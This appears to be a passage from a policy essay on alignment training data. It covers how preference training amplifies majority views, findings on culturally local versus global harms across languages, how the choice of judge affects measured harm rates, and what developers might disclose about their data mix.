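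For contested values, the best available judges are probably representative panels, together with the people most affected and experts to explain the facts. But training on a balanced panel's preferences may not produce a balanced model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that if 80% of people prefer one of two responses, a model trained with $\beta = 0.1$ gives that response 99.9999% of the time. If the starting model had no preference, training turns odds of 4 to 1 into $4^{10}$, or about a million to 1. Even if the minority's share doubled to 40%, the model would give its preferred response less than 2% of the time.

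The usual training penalty both keeps a model close to its starting point and keeps its responses varied. Slocum and colleagues propose a training method that controls these two effects separately. In theory, one setting makes the model give each response as often as people prefer it. In their experiments, quality began to fall as they moved towards that setting, and an intermediate setting worked best.

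Exact proportionality might not be fair. If a thousand people ask how to reduce inequality and the model tells 800 of them to raise the minimum wage and 200 to cut taxes, each person hears only one side. On such questions a single reply that explains both views seems better, and a panel could judge whether it represents each side fairly. A model should not answer crisis messages proportionally either, because a fifth of suicidal users would then get a reply that only a fifth of judges preferred.

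Tone and style can mostly be left to users. Someone who wants short, blunt recipes can have them without affecting anyone else, so the developer can offer settings and use ordinary feedback to choose the defaults. But the minimum standard should take over when tone becomes harmful, such as when a model's flattery leads someone to stop taking their medication.

### Harms that differ between places

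Setting even a minimum standard requires local knowledge. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), native speakers of eight languages wrote about 900 harmful prompts per language. They marked each prompt as a global harm, which people anywhere would recognise, or a local one, which depends on a particular culture or history. A question about how many detergent capsules would kill someone is global, while the prompt about the Badjao is local.

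The share of local harms ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The writers probably had different ideas of what to include, since Filipino speakers are unlikely to face more than twice the proportion of local harms that Arabic speakers do. The mix therefore probably reflected the writers' choices before training began.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model in six of the languages, with safety examples making up 15% of the data. They varied which kind of harm those examples covered:

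| Safety examples | Harmful replies to local prompts | Harmful replies to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global harms only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local harms only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on local harms worked best even for global ones, which suggests that attention to small communities need not come at everyone else's expense. The advantage may not be dependable, though. It appeared in a model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and after fine-tuning alone the three versions were within two percentage points of one another.

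Harmful replies in French fell by 32% overall, but harmful replies to local French prompts became more common. A developer who looked only at the total or the average across languages would have missed the increase.

The choice of judge made an even bigger difference. GPT-4 rated about 14% of the final model's replies harmful, while native speakers rated 30.5% of a sample harmful. Both judges found that training had greatly improved the model. But a company that promised a harm rate below 15% could claim success using GPT-4's ratings even though native speakers found about twice that rate. Whoever sets a minimum standard therefore has to say who will check it, and for local harms the checkers should be local.

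### What a developer would have to disclose

People can't contest a decision about proportions if they don't know what it was. A single figure such as "15% safety data" tells them very little, because it could refer to one stage of training or to all of them. A useful disclosure would have to contain:

- the number and share of examples of each kind, given separately for demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning prompts, and broken down by language
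- an estimate of how common each kind is in real use
- where the prompts came from, such as user logs, hired writers or another model, and what the developer filtered out
- anything that makes some examples count more, including repetition, weights in the loss and the relative weights of separate rewards
- who judged the responses, where they live, what they know about the subject, what instructions they followed and how the developer handled disagreement
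- the target the developer was aiming for, with test results for each kind of prompt

The categories matter as much as the numbers, because a broad topic label can hide the crisis messages inside it.

Some developers already publish much of this. The Allen Institute for AI releases the datasets it uses to align its OLMo models, so anyone can count what is in them. Research papers often give the mix for an experiment. For example, Aakanksha and colleagues report 5,457 safety examples in a set of 35,457. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish test results and descriptions of how their models should behave, but none appears to have published the full alignment mix of a leading model.

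Current law does little to change this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary can list sources without showing how much weight each kind of situation received. The General Services Administration's clause slightly rewards openness. According to Will, contractors don't have to pass down certain rules about foreign control for models whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data.

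Companies have some good reasons not to publish their alignment data. Publishing red-team prompts could help attackers, and publishing real crisis messages would betray the people who sent them. Neither reason applies to publishing the number or share of examples in each category. Commercial secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because a detailed breakdown could help competitors, but a company could show the full figures to an independent auditor and publish a coarser version.

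Publishing the proportions can also mislead readers if they take a large share of data on a topic as proof that the developer cares about it. A developer could double its published share of crisis data by adding easy examples that the model already answers well. Developers therefore need to publish test results beside the shares, and someone else should choose some of the tests.
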